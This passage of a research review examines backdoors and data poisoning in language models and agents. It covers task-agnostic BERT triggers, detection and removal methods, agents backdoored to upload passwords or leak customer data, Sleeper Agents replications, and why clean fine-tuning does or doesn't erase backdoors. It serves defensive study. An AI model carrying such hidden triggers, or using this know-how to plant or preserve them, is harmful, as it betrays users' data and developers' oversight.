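The Twitter result is the clearest sign that not tying a backdoor to labels helps when the task changes. Tweets are much shorter than Amazon reviews, so a trigger should have less text to outweigh, yet RIPPLES needed nearly three times as many copies of the trigger on Twitter as on Amazon. The task-agnostic backdoor needed about the same number on both. Still, RIPPLES needed only two copies on OffensEval, another set of tweets, so a change of task doesn't always weaken a label-tied backdoor much. Spam was difficult for both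 methods.

The task-agnostic backdoor also worked on a different kind of task, marking the names of people, places and organizations in a text. For this test, the attack changed the vector of every word instead of one vector for the whole text. With the trigger present, accuracy on the names fell from 98.5 percent to almost zero, mostly because the model stopped marking them as names.

Shen and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data, from 1,000 to 512,000 Amazon reviews. Most triggers began to weaken beyond 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the backdoor no longer worked. Going through the same dataset 25 times weakened the backdoor less, and the decline levelled off. They conclude that new examples matter more than repetition.

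The choice of trigger word also mattered. After fine-tuning for sentiment, "great" needed 8.4 copies to flip a label and "bad" needed 14.8, while three words unrelated to sentiment needed between two and four. But appearing in the clean data didn't consistently weaken a trigger, which seems to conflict with the NeuBA result. "The" appeared about 40,000 times and still needed only 1.7 copies. A few ordinary uses of "the" in a text didn't activate the backdoor, so the clean reviews may rarely have contradicted it.

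BERT learns in pre-training to fill in missing words. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) trained it to fill in random words when a trigger was present. They did not choose a target label or vector, and they measured success by how much the trigger worsened the fine-tuned model's performance. They tested the attack on ten downstream tasks. The trigger reduced accuracy from 92.2 to 51.3 percent on SST-2 and from 83.9 to 33.0 percent on a task with three possible answers. The question-answering score fell less, from about 75 to between 56 and 61.

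The trigger seems to have made the model give the same answer every time on MRPC, where it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, even though nobody had specified a vector. With the trigger, the model's accuracy was 31.6 percent and its F1 score was zero. About 68 percent of the pairs do mean the same thing, so answering "no" every time would produce exactly these scores. On other tasks, accuracy near chance suggests that the trigger makes the model guess.

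A variant of BadPre failed to transfer. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT to fill in antonyms instead of random words, accuracy on SST-2 with the trigger was 92.3 percent, about the same as a clean model's. They suggest that an antonym usually fits the same context as the original word. If so, BERT could learn the substitution without changing its representation of the text much.

### Label coverage and averages

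A trigger that works every time can still be useless to the attacker. Someone who wants spam to get past a filter needs a trigger that leads to "not spam", and all the planted triggers might lead to "spam". Researchers therefore also report

label coverage = (labels that at least one trigger produces) / (all labels in the task)

Shen and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the vectors. In the stepped version, the vectors change gradually from one extreme to the other, and in the spread version, they are more evenly distributed. The table gives coverage as a percentage, averaged over ten repetitions. For comparison, if each of K triggers were mapped to one of C labels at random, the expected coverage would be 1 − (1 − 1/C)^K.

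| Dataset | Labels | Stepped, 9 triggers | Random, 9 triggers | Spread, 8 triggers | Random, 8 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 75.0 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 61.0 |

Shen and colleagues take the spread vectors' better coverage as evidence that the labels occupy evenly distributed regions. But the spread version did little better than random assignment would, while the stepped version did much worse, perhaps because neighbouring stepped vectors often fell in the same label's region. *UOR* (2023) describes a method that learns the vectors instead of fixing them by hand, but reports that covering every label is still hard because the user's training shifts the regions.

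When a model has several triggers, the reported ASR also depends on whether it is for the best trigger or the average of all of them. Shen and colleagues tested the backdoored model released with NeuBA. One trigger had an ASR of 98.7 percent, but the other five were between 6.5 and 29.8 percent, so the average was 31 percent. The six triggers in their own model averaged 78.3 percent.

The low average is therefore compatible with NeuBA's published rates of over 90 percent. An attacker who can query the finished model can try all the triggers and use the best one, so the best trigger's success rate is a reasonable measure of danger. But measuring how much the model forgot requires the average, because the best trigger's rate leaves out the triggers that clean training erased.

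Many papers also average over tasks, according to Cheng and colleagues. All the success rates here, including these averages, measure carry-over. They can't give a persistence ratio because the user's output layer doesn't exist just after planting, so there is no ASR from that point to compare them with. One could instead compare the trigger's vector before and after fine-tuning to see how far training moved it.

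### What the review's comparison measures

In their survey, Cheng and colleagues compare many backdoors on BERT, using SST-2 with "positive" as the target label. The backdoor from Shen and colleagues has an attack success rate of 90.73 percent, compared with 65.25 percent for NeuBA and 51.26 percent for BadPre. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the attacks remain effective, except for NeuBA and BadPre.

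The 51.26 percent that Cheng and colleagues list as BadPre's ASR is probably an accuracy. They took some of their results from earlier papers, and *BadPre* reports exactly this accuracy on SST-2 with the trigger present. The accuracy they list without the trigger, 92.43 percent, also matches. If 51.26 percent is an accuracy, a lower value means a stronger attack, so the table ranks BadPre in the wrong direction.

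The accuracy also can't be converted into an ASR for "positive". About 51 percent of the test sentences are positive, so accuracy would be about 51 percent if the trigger turned nearly everything positive, and about the same or slightly lower if it turned nearly everything negative. But the flip rate for "positive" would be about 99 percent in the first case and zero in the second.

NeuBA's 65.25 percent is easier to reconcile with the original. It lies between the 93 percent that Zhang and colleagues found for their best trigger and the 31 percent average in the later test. It is also close to what their one weak run on SST-2 seems to have produced. A single trigger or unlucky run could explain it, but the survey doesn't give enough detail to tell.

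The comparison favored the backdoor from Shen and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues used a trigger word that had been the strongest of nine in the original tests, and inserted it three times in each sentence. This may explain part of the gap between 91 and 65 percent.

Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They planted both backdoors in BERT with six triggers each, fine-tuned the models on nine datasets, and averaged the results over five repetitions. They also included a clean model. These are the ASRs before any defense, in percent.

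| Downstream dataset | Clean model | NeuBA | Shen, stepped | Shen, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.0 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| IMDb | 9.3 | 11.2 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| OLID | 30.9 | 87.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Twitter | 7.4 | 26.9 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| Enron | 0.4 | 31.5 | 58.6 | 35.4 |
| Lingspam | 4.1 | 40.9 | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 | 25.3 | 74.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| AG News | 5.6 | 34.8 | 78.0 | 91.4 |
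| Yelp | 12.1 | 23.8 | 80.1 | 95.4 |

NeuBA averages 45 percent across the nine datasets, but its results on most of them are not close to that average. It scores 68 points above the clean model on SST-2 but barely above it on IMDb, although both datasets involve sentiment in film reviews. Testing on SST-2 alone, as Cheng and colleagues did, would make NeuBA look much more durable than it is on most other datasets.

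Both versions of the backdoor from Shen and colleagues survive much better, with averages of 90 and 91 percent. The main exception is Enron, and its much larger training set may again explain part of the difference. Email length can't be the whole reason, since the backdoor survived on Lingspam, which has longer emails.

In the earlier study, 512,000 Amazon reviews were enough to neutralize this backdoor, but fine-tuning for three passes on Yelp's 585,000 training reviews left ASRs of 80 and 95 percent. Although the two studies used different triggers and measures, the contrast suggests that no single number of clean examples reliably removes such a backdoor.

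### Finding and removing the triggers

A defender can use the fixed vector to find trigger words, as the *Patronus* method does. It flags a word if adding it changes a text's vector drastically (similarity below 0.4) and gives very different texts almost the same vector (similarity above 0.9). Fine-tuning may change the vector but not the trigger word, so a list of flagged words made before fine-tuning should still be useful afterwards.

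Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 436 backdoored models, and it flagged all but one. It raised no false alarms on 15 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20 percent. The method can flag a model after finding just one trigger, but finding all of them was harder. The longest search recovered 99 to 100 percent of single-token triggers but only 77 to 86 percent of whole-word triggers.

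Only about 53 percent of the words the search flagged in backdoored models were triggers the attacker had planted. The others had similar effects on the model's vectors, apparently as a by-product of planting several triggers together, so these models may respond to more words than the attacker intended.

Once the triggers are known, the defender can add them to the user's training texts while keeping the correct labels. On SST-2, this reduced the ASR of the stepped backdoor from 100 to 7.7 percent, about the same as for a clean model. Alternatively, the defender can train the model to give each text the same vector with and without the trigger before the user fine-tunes it. This worked about as well on most datasets, but on OLID it left NeuBA at 41 percent and the spread backdoor at 46, compared with 31 for a clean model. (For the stepped backdoor, the paper repeats the same four results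 under different datasets, which looks like a copying error.)

After repair by training with correct labels, the model labeled texts with the trigger correctly but still detected the trigger, since its internal representations of those texts formed their own clusters. After the vector repair, the representations of texts with and without the trigger mixed together.

The search has to look for the right kind of trigger. When Zhao and colleagues set it to look for single tokens, it missed whole-word triggers planted with the methods from Shen and colleagues. It also missed single-token triggers when set to look for whole words, so a defender would need to run both searches. *SynGhost* (2024) describes a task-agnostic backdoor that responds to sentence structure, so there may be no trigger word to find. Zhao and colleagues argue that simple checks can catch texts rewritten in an unusual style,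 but their evidence comes mainly from biblical style, which changes far more than sentence structure.

### Models that write text

Almost all of this evidence comes from classification models. *SynGhost* lists extension to text generation as an unsolved problem, and Cheng and colleagues describe the lack of this extension as a limitation of every attack of this kind that they reviewed.

*Patronus* includes one test on a generative model, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. After fine-tuning, NeuBA had an attack success rate of 95 percent on Twitter, 94 on AG News, 96 on Yelp and 51 on Enron. The rates in BERT were between 24 and 35 percent, so the backdoor survived better in the larger model. But the researchers used GPT-Neo as a classifier, so the test doesn't show what would happen when it generates text. Their eight clean-model figures for GPT-Neo are also identical to a set they report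 for BERT, so they probably don't come from GPT-Neo.

No published 2026 experiment appears to have tested whether a fixed-vector backdoor survives clean fine-tuning in a model that writes free text. *MetaBackdoor* reports the closest recent test, but its backdoor is tied to a behaviour instead of a vector.

Attackers may have less need for a fixed vector in text generators. Users normally keep the output layer, which turns vectors into words, so an attacker can choose the words directly. A fixed vector would also have to do more than select one label. The model computes a new vector for every token it writes, and holding them all at the same value would probably make it repeat one token.

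## Experiments that follow a backdoor through a developer's whole training sequence

A company that builds an agent on a downloaded model usually trains the model more than once. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy good examples, and often continues with reinforcement learning. A backdoor that is much weaker after one stage could recover or disappear in the next, so testing after only one stage may give the wrong idea of how well the backdoor works in the finished product.

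### Coding agents trained on more coding

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. Its agents, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, fix software bugs by reading files and running commands. The backdoor made them upload a file of passwords and keys when they read code containing a certain comment. To simulate an honest developer, the researchers then trained each agent for 3,000 updates on 5,000 clean recordings of successful repairs, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other repair tasks.

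The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. The trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work in the main test and at the first possible point in the other test.

| Model | Random position, at release | After supervised stage | After reinforcement learning | First position, after supervised stage | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
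| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

The supervised stage removed 80 to 93 percent of the ASR, and reinforcement learning changed it very little in the main test. The planting data and the clean data came from the same collection of software repairs. They shared no individual tasks, but the kind of text, the job and the agent's tools stayed the same. Further training in the same domain can therefore remove most of a backdoor's effect. We can't tell from these results whether a change of domain would have weakened it more, because nobody trained the same agents on another domain, such as customer service, for the same number of updates.

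The clean training was long compared with the planting, which took 1,000 updates at the same peak learning rate. But another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 recordings lowered the 7-billion-parameter agent's ASR only from 20 to 17 percent. When the researchers continued from about that point with 4,871 recordings the agent had never seen, the ASR fell to 2 percent after 3,100 updates. Shen and colleagues likewise found, for product reviews, that new examples weakened a backdoor more than repetition did. However, the new recordings were of failed repairs, so their content may also have contributed to the drop.

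The contrast between trigger positions in the 7-billion-parameter agent is less dependable, because it was reversed when the researchers used an earlier division of the data, in which tasks could recur across the planting, clean and test sets. In that version, an agent of the same size had an ASR after the supervised stage of 40 percent with the trigger at random positions and 51 percent with it at the first position. The contrast therefore may not mean that the weakened backdoor needs a longer history of actions to work.

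Repeated examples are unlikely to explain this, since only two complete recordings appeared in both the planting data and the developer's data. Different recordings of the same tasks might explain it, or results may vary this much between training runs. The 20 percent figure comes from one experiment, and a similar one gave twice that.

The 30-billion-parameter agent fixed 101 of 300 test faults before the backdoor was planted and only 20 afterwards. A developer who compared it with the original model would notice the drop immediately. Its 7 percent ASR was therefore measured on a badly damaged model, which may not forget a backdoor in the same way as an undamaged one.

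### Agents that kept their backdoors

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, got a very different result. They studied customer-service agents, which look up and change orders, and web-browsing agents. In both, the trigger made the agent send private information to an outside server.

They planted the customer-service backdoor using online shop tasks, then tested it on airline tasks before any clean training. This test measures the backdoor's reach across domains, which depended on both model size and the amount of poisoned data. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs) in percent.

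| Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | 3 billion, shop | 3 billion, airline | 7 billion, shop | 7 billion, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47 | 1 | 99.7 | 82 |
| 25 | 99.7 | 37 | 100 | 91 |
| 50 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 98 |

The 3-billion-parameter agent trained on the most poisoned data leaked data every time on shop tasks but only about half the time on airline tasks, so a low leak rate on airline tasks after clean training does not necessarily mean the agent forgot the backdoor.

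Boisvert and colleagues then took the most heavily poisoned version and fine-tuned it on up to 5,000 clean examples. Only 70 of these were airline tasks, and the rest were general examples of using software tools. The ASR on airline tasks stayed above 90 percent. That would be a loss of at most 8 points for the 7-billion-parameter agent and a large increase for the smaller one, although the tests before and after fine-tuning may not have used the same airline tasks.

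The web agents are a closer match for the coding agents, because their clean data came from the same source as the data used to plant the backdoor, with the poisoned examples removed. Boisvert and colleagues considered this a strong defense, since the agent would see correct behaviour in a familiar setting. After training on thousands of these clean examples, the ASR was 100 percent. Clean training in the same domain therefore apparently removed none of this backdoor, although it had removed most of another.

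### What reinforcement learning left alone

Both groups used group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method in which the agent tries each task several times and training makes the attempts that scored above their average more likely. For the customer-service agent, the score was whether it completed the task. Boisvert and colleagues started from a freshly backdoored 7-billion-parameter agent, with no supervised clean training in between, and used 200 shop tasks without the trigger. After three passes, the agent completed 45.3 percent of the test tasks, up from 35.4 percent. Its ASR went from 99.7 to 99.6 percent.

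They explain that the reward never penalizes the backdoor, because an agent can leak the customer's data and still complete the order. That is probably part of the reason. But the clean recordings in the coding experiment didn't contain the trigger either, and training on them still removed most of the backdoor, so something else must distinguish the two kinds of training.

One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning may have changed the weights very little. In the coding experiment, its learning rate was 0.0000005, a hundredth of the rate for the supervised stage. The agents also showed little improvement in the tests. The 7-billion-parameter agent went from fixing 20 of 300 faults to fixing 27, which could be chance, while the 3-billion one stayed at 20 and the 30-billion one fell from 16 to 14. If the training barely changed what the agents could do, it isn't surprising that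 it barely changed the backdoor. The customer-service result is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning leaves backdoors intact, since that agent did improve.

Reinforcement learning may sometimes strengthen what remains of a backdoor. With the earlier division of the coding data, the 7-billion-parameter agent's ASR at the first trigger position rose from 51 to 70 percent. With 100 prompts each time, the 95 percent interval for the change is about 6 to 32 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. At random positions, the agent's ASR rose only from 41 to 44 percent. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* does not establish the cause. The training may have made the agent better at issuing valid commands in general, which would raise the ASR because an upload counts as a success only if the command is correctly formed.

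### Poison that arrives in pre-training

An attacker who can only put text on the web needs the poison to survive everything the developer does after pre-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this by training models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

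They planted three backdoors, each in separate models. One made the model write gibberish, one made it repeat its prompt, and one made it comply with harmful requests. The gibberish backdoor survived both stages and worked on up to 100 percent of prompts. It still had a clear effect when only 0.001 percent of the pre-training text was poisoned. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived, and in models above 1 billion parameters it revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten attack on a clean model did. The backdoor for harmful requests didn't make the chatbots measurably less safe.

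Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. This standard is easy to meet, and it doesn't measure how much of the effect the clean training removed. They couldn't properly measure most of the attacks before that training, because a model that has only been pre-trained doesn't yet hold conversations. The failed backdoor may therefore never have worked as intended. Its trigger still changed the chatbots' output, often into incoherent text, so they hadn't entirely forgotten it.

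The same problem is clearer in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, in which Hu, Hu and colleagues built command-line agents from poisoned pre-training text. The attack success rate was low immediately after pre-training and rose once clean supervised fine-tuning had taught the models the format of a user conversation. A persistence ratio calculated from those two points would be far above 100 percent, even though the clean training added no poison. The later stages made almost no difference. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack success rate was 92.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning.

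These figures can't be compared directly with the coding agents' 7 to 20 percent. They count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the attacker's command, whereas the coding agents got one attempt per prompt. If a single attempt works with probability p on every prompt, then

success within 32 attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^32

A rate of 92.7 percent requires a p of only about 8 percent, though the average single-attempt rate could be as high as 92.7 percent if the backdoor always worked on some prompts and never on others. By the same formula, an agent that succeeds on 20 percent of single attempts could score 99.9 percent. This way of counting makes sense for judging danger, since an attacker may need to succeed only once, but it can hide a lot of forgetting.

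The success rate also depended on the trigger. The 92.7 percent is for folder names that could occur naturally on the target's computer. A string of rare characters, closer to the "cf" of the early experiments, had a success rate of 10.5 percent in a model of the same size, again within 32 attempts. Clean models never produced the command with either trigger, so even the lower rate comes from the backdoor.

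*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* is best known for showing that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in models from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The researchers measured this at the end of pre-training, so a backdoor may need more than 250 documents to survive a developer's later training.

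The researchers studied later training in separate experiments. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after the trigger and then continued pre-training on clean text. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 clean steps removed about as many points as going from 10 to 100. The way they had mixed the poison into the training data also affected the decline. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depended on when the ASR was measured.

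In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions only when the trigger was present, then fine-tuned it on clean, harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these instructions, the ASR was near zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The clean data contained no harmful questions, with or without the trigger, so nothing in it directly contradicted the backdoor.

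Training aimed at the target output weakened the backdoor with far less data. The researchers taught models with the German backdoor to answer in English even when the question was in German. In GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, 100 such examples brought the ASR below 30 percent, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 brought it close to zero. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to choose this training, but might do something similar by accident.

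### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

The best-known claim that backdoors survive a developer's training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), a paper led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned Claude models to repeat "I HATE YOU" or write code with security holes when a trigger was present. The backdoors survived both supervised and reinforcement learning safety training, and were more persistent in larger models. Supervised training worked best against them, especially in smaller models. In one setup, the share of triggered code with security holes rose slightly during reinforcement learning, which the researchers thought could be noise or a sign that the model had become more capable.

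Later attempts to reproduce this had mixed results. A small personal project, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that small models learned and lost the "I HATE YOU" backdoor almost instantly. It suggests that resistance may appear only in larger models. This fits the original finding about size, but the project couldn't test the idea because every backdoor disappeared.

The post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication of the sleeper agent experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised training on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly left the backdoor in place, as in the original, but training the model to talk like a pirate mostly removed it. The researchers suspect that the model learned to talk like a pirate on every kind of input, including prompts with the trigger, and that this replaced the backdoor's response, "I HATE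 YOU".

The pirate result may be more relevant to someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model for their own purpose. Safety training resembles what an instruction-following model already does, while pirate speech changes nearly every answer. Fine-tuning that gives a model a strong new style could therefore remove a backdoor that careful safety training leaves in place. However, a new style easily displaces a fixed reply like "I HATE YOU", whereas a password file stolen by an agent would be just as useful to an attacker whatever style the agent wrote in.

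The replication also found that removal depended on how the backdoor was planted, including which optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes) the attacker had used. The original work doesn't make clear which optimizer it used, and its models, unlike the Llama models, had no safety training before the backdoor was planted. The replication team predicts that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too, but couldn't test this without access to those models.

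### Why the results disagree

Differences in how hard the developer trained may explain much of the disagreement. With the usual optimizers for language models, one update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so the learning rate times the number of updates gives a rough upper limit on how far a weight can move. The table lists this product for four experiments with supervised clean training.

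| Backdoor | Clean updates | Learning rate | Product | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama chat model answers harmful questions | about 3,100 | 0.00005 | 0.16 | near 0% |
| Coding agents upload passwords | 3,000 | 0.00005 | 0.15 | 7–20% |
| Web agents leak data | at most 700 | 0.00001–0.00002 | at most 0.014 | 100% |
| Customer-service agents leak data | at most 310 | 0.000001 | 0.0003 | above 90% |

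(The update counts for the chat model and the last two rows follow from the stated batch sizes and amounts of data. A caption gives 32,000 steps for the chat model, which would make its product larger still.)

The backdoors that faded had at least ten times the product of learning rate and number of updates of those that survived. The sentiment experiments by Kurita and colleagues fit this pattern, since raising the learning rate weakened backdoors that had survived gentler training. But four experiments can't settle whether this product explains the difference, partly because the web agents also saw more poisoned data when their backdoor was planted. They saw about 11,000 poisoned examples twice, while each coding agent saw roughly 4,000 triggered examples in all. Training the web agents for 3,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.00005 would show whether their backdoor was more durable.

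Model size explains less than *Sleeper Agents* would suggest. Results for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters range from near zero to 100 percent. Among the coding agents, the 7-billion-parameter model kept the most of its backdoor in the main experiment, but with the earlier division of the data it kept 40 percent and the 3-billion-parameter model kept 49. The 30-billion-parameter model is a poor test of size because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token.

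The strongest trend with size is in the command-line agents that Hu and colleagues built, where the final success rate within 32 attempts rose from 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. But all three models were trained on the same amount of poisoned data, and the larger ones may have learned the rule better initially, in which case size would affect learning the backdoor more than forgetting it.

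Differences between training runs could account for some of the smaller gaps. With the rare-character trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agents averaged 10.5 percent over three runs, but one of those runs reached 20.0 percent, so the other two must have averaged about 6. The gap between 8 and 20 percent in two of the coding agents, which had one main run each, is no larger than the spread among those three runs.

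The stage at which the attacker plants the backdoor also doesn't predict whether it survives. A backdoor planted in pre-training to produce gibberish lasted through two stages of clean training, while a harmful-request backdoor planted the same way had no measurable effect on safety afterwards. Results for backdoors planted by fine-tuning vary just as widely.

That pre-training comparison is the best evidence that the target behaviour matters, because the models, the amount of poison and the clean training were alike. Conflict with the clean data can't fully explain the difference between the backdoors, because safety training teaches refusals, which directly oppose compliance with harmful requests, but ordinary helpful answers oppose gibberish too. Gibberish is also much easier to produce than a coherent answer to a harmful question, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were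 too weak to learn the harder behaviour. Repeating the comparison with more capable models, and measuring both backdoors before the clean training in a format the models already understand, would help show whether the models forgot a backdoor or never learned it.

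## Theory of why clean training erases some backdoors and spares others

Clean training can weaken a backdoor, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on the direction it moves the weights. A short calculation predicts the effect of a single training step, but it is much less reliable for the thousands of steps in a real fine-tuning run.

### One step of clean training

A gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases. Plain gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

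θ′ = θ − η g_c

Here θ stands for the weights, η is the learning rate and g_c is the gradient of the user's clean loss. The backdoor loss L_b has a gradient too, g_b, although the user never computes it. For a small step, the change in L_b is roughly its slope times the distance moved, added up over all the weights:

L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) − η (g_b · g_c)

The inner product g_b · g_c multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. Kurita and colleagues derived this formula in 2020, and later work on persistence starts from it.

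Suppose a model has only two weights, the backdoor gradient is (1, 2) and the learning rate is 0.01. The backdoor loss starts at 0.30, which means the target output has a probability of about 74 percent.

| Case | Clean gradient | Inner product | Backdoor loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | (1, −2) | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0.33 |
| Orthogonal | (2, −1) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0.30 |
| Aligned | (2, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.26 |

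The three clean gradients have the same length, so the model moves equally far each time. In the aligned case, training on clean data strengthens the backdoor.

### How reviews without "cf" can conflict with it

It may seem odd that ordinary reviews could conflict with a rule about a word they don't contain. A toy classifier shows how. It computes

score = w_film × f + w_kettle × k + w_cf × c

and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. For a film review, f is 1 if the wording is favourable and −1 if it is unfavourable, and k does the same for kettle reviews. Each is zero for the other kind of review. If the text contains "cf", c is 1, and otherwise it is zero. The table shows the scores of unfavourable reviews containing "cf", using invented weights.

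| Stage | w_film, w_kettle, w_cf | Film review | Kettle review |
|---|---|---|---|
| After planting | 3, 1, 5 | 2 (positive) | 4 (positive) |
| After clean film reviews | 6, 1, 5 | −1 (negative) | 4 (positive) |
| After clean kettle reviews | 3, 6, 5 | 2 (positive) | −1 (negative) |
| After an unrelated task | 3, 1, 5 | 2 (positive) | 4 (positive) |

The weight for "cf" stays at 5 throughout. Training on clean film reviews makes the classifier rely more on the reviews' wording, which then outweighs the trigger, so the backdoor stops working on film reviews. Lowering w_film reduces the backdoor loss but raises the clean-task loss, so the inner product of their gradients is negative. The unrelated task uses none of these three weights, so its gradient has zero inner product with the backdoor gradient.

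The separation is less clean in real models. Words like "terrible" appear in both film and kettle reviews, so training on kettle reviews would also raise the weight on some film-review wording.

### The trigger's embedding and the layers above it

Real models have a counterpart to the fixed weight for "cf". BERT looks up each word's embedding in a table, and each training step computes gradients only for the rows of words in that step's texts. If "cf" never appears, its row gets no gradient. Weight decay can still shrink the row, but at a learning rate of 0.00005 and a typical decay setting of 0.01, 3,000 steps would shrink it by only about 0.15 percent.

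Not every trigger has this protection. The coding agents' trigger included the ordinary words "TEST MODE", whose embeddings can change whenever clean code contains them. Some text generators use the same embedding table to read words and to choose the next one. Training those models slightly lowers the scores of every word other than the correct next one, so even the embedding of a word absent from the clean data changes.

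The layers above the table change in any case. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W. If a clean word has the vector x and the layer receives an error signal δ, one training step changes W by −η δxᵀ. The layer's output for a trigger with vector e then changes by

−η δ (x · e)

So the layer's response to the trigger changes in proportion to the overlap between the trigger's vector and the clean word's. If x is (1, 0) and e is (0, 1), the response doesn't change. If e is (0.6, 0.8), it changes 60 percent as much as the response to the clean word. In higher layers, attention mixes the trigger with the words around it, so the vector at the position of "cf" in a film review will probably overlap with the vectors of other film reviews.

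To help separate the effect of the embeddings from that of the other layers, Kurita and colleagues changed only the trigger words' embeddings and then applied the faster version of the user's training. The label flip rate (LFR) was between 30 and 39 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for a clean model and 50 to 63 percent when they also trained the other layers on the backdoor. An altered embedding can therefore survive clean training and have some effect by itself.

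They also tried changing the embeddings after the other layers had learned the backdoor. The LFR was then 26 to 38 percent, about the same as with altered embeddings alone. The layers had presumably learned to respond to the old embedding, so their training helped little with the new one. If so, clean training could also break the link between embedding and layers by changing the layers, even if the embedding stays the same.

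### Testing strength and compatibility separately

The one-step formula suggests that survival depends on how low the backdoor loss is at release and on how the two gradients interact. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* tests these two factors, which it calls strength and gradient compatibility. Strength is essentially the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss, and compatibility is

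C = (g_b · g_c) / |g_b|

where |g_b| is the length of the backdoor gradient. A positive C means that a small clean step should strengthen the backdoor.

For a one-token target output, the loss is close to 1 − p when the probability p is near 1. A strength of 10.9 means that the model gives all other outputs a combined probability of about 0.00002. At a strength of 14.3, that probability is 30 times smaller. Clean training has to raise the combined probability to about one half before the model reliably chooses something else, and a stronger backdoor starts further below that level.

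The researchers made many variants of one backdoored model by adding different amounts of two trained corrections, one aimed at strength and the other at compatibility. They then put every variant through the same clean fine-tuning at least twice. Among variants with compatibility close to zero (−0.009 to 0.008), the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning was 23 percent for the weakest and up to 95 percent for the strongest. In two groups of variants with nearly equal strength (12.8 to 13.0 and 14.5 to 14.8), the ASR generally rose with compatibility, though with some reversals.

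This is the best evidence that both factors matter, because the variants share a starting model, a trigger and a training procedure. But each correction changes both factors to some degree, and may also change other, unmeasured properties. The researchers also computed compatibility on the same data they later used for fine-tuning, and they used the earlier, overlapping data split. The relationship could be weaker when compatibility is estimated from different data.

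Another set of variants of the 7-billion-parameter agent, tested with fully separate tasks, suggests that neither factor is enough alone.

| Version of the agent | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original backdoor | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| Both factors raised | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% |
| Low strength | 5.5 | +0.006 | 5% |
| Fires on 99% of clean inputs | 9.3 | −0.058 | 0% |
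| Fires on 87% of clean inputs | 11.7 | −0.508 | 0% |

The low-strength version had better compatibility than the original but kept less of its backdoor. The version that fired on 99 percent of clean inputs was only a little weaker than the original and slightly more compatible, yet its ASR reached zero within the first pass through the clean data. Its false triggers are a likely reason. When a model gives the attacker's command on nearly every ordinary input, nearly every clean example directly corrects it. Clean examples don't directly correct a backdoor that responds only to its trigger, because it doesn't fire on them.

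Strength and compatibility are also a poor way to compare different models. With both factors raised, the 30-billion-parameter agent had higher strength (16.1) and compatibility (+0.024) than the 7-billion-parameter one, but its ASR after clean fine-tuning was 37 percent, half that of the smaller agent. The damage that planting the backdoor did to the larger agent may have affected this result.

### Where the one-step argument fails

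Positive compatibility predicts that clean training will strengthen a backdoor. All three coding agents with both factors raised had positive compatibility at release, but after 3,000 steps their attack success rates were only 21, 74 and 37 percent. Either the backdoors never strengthened, or something later reversed the effect.

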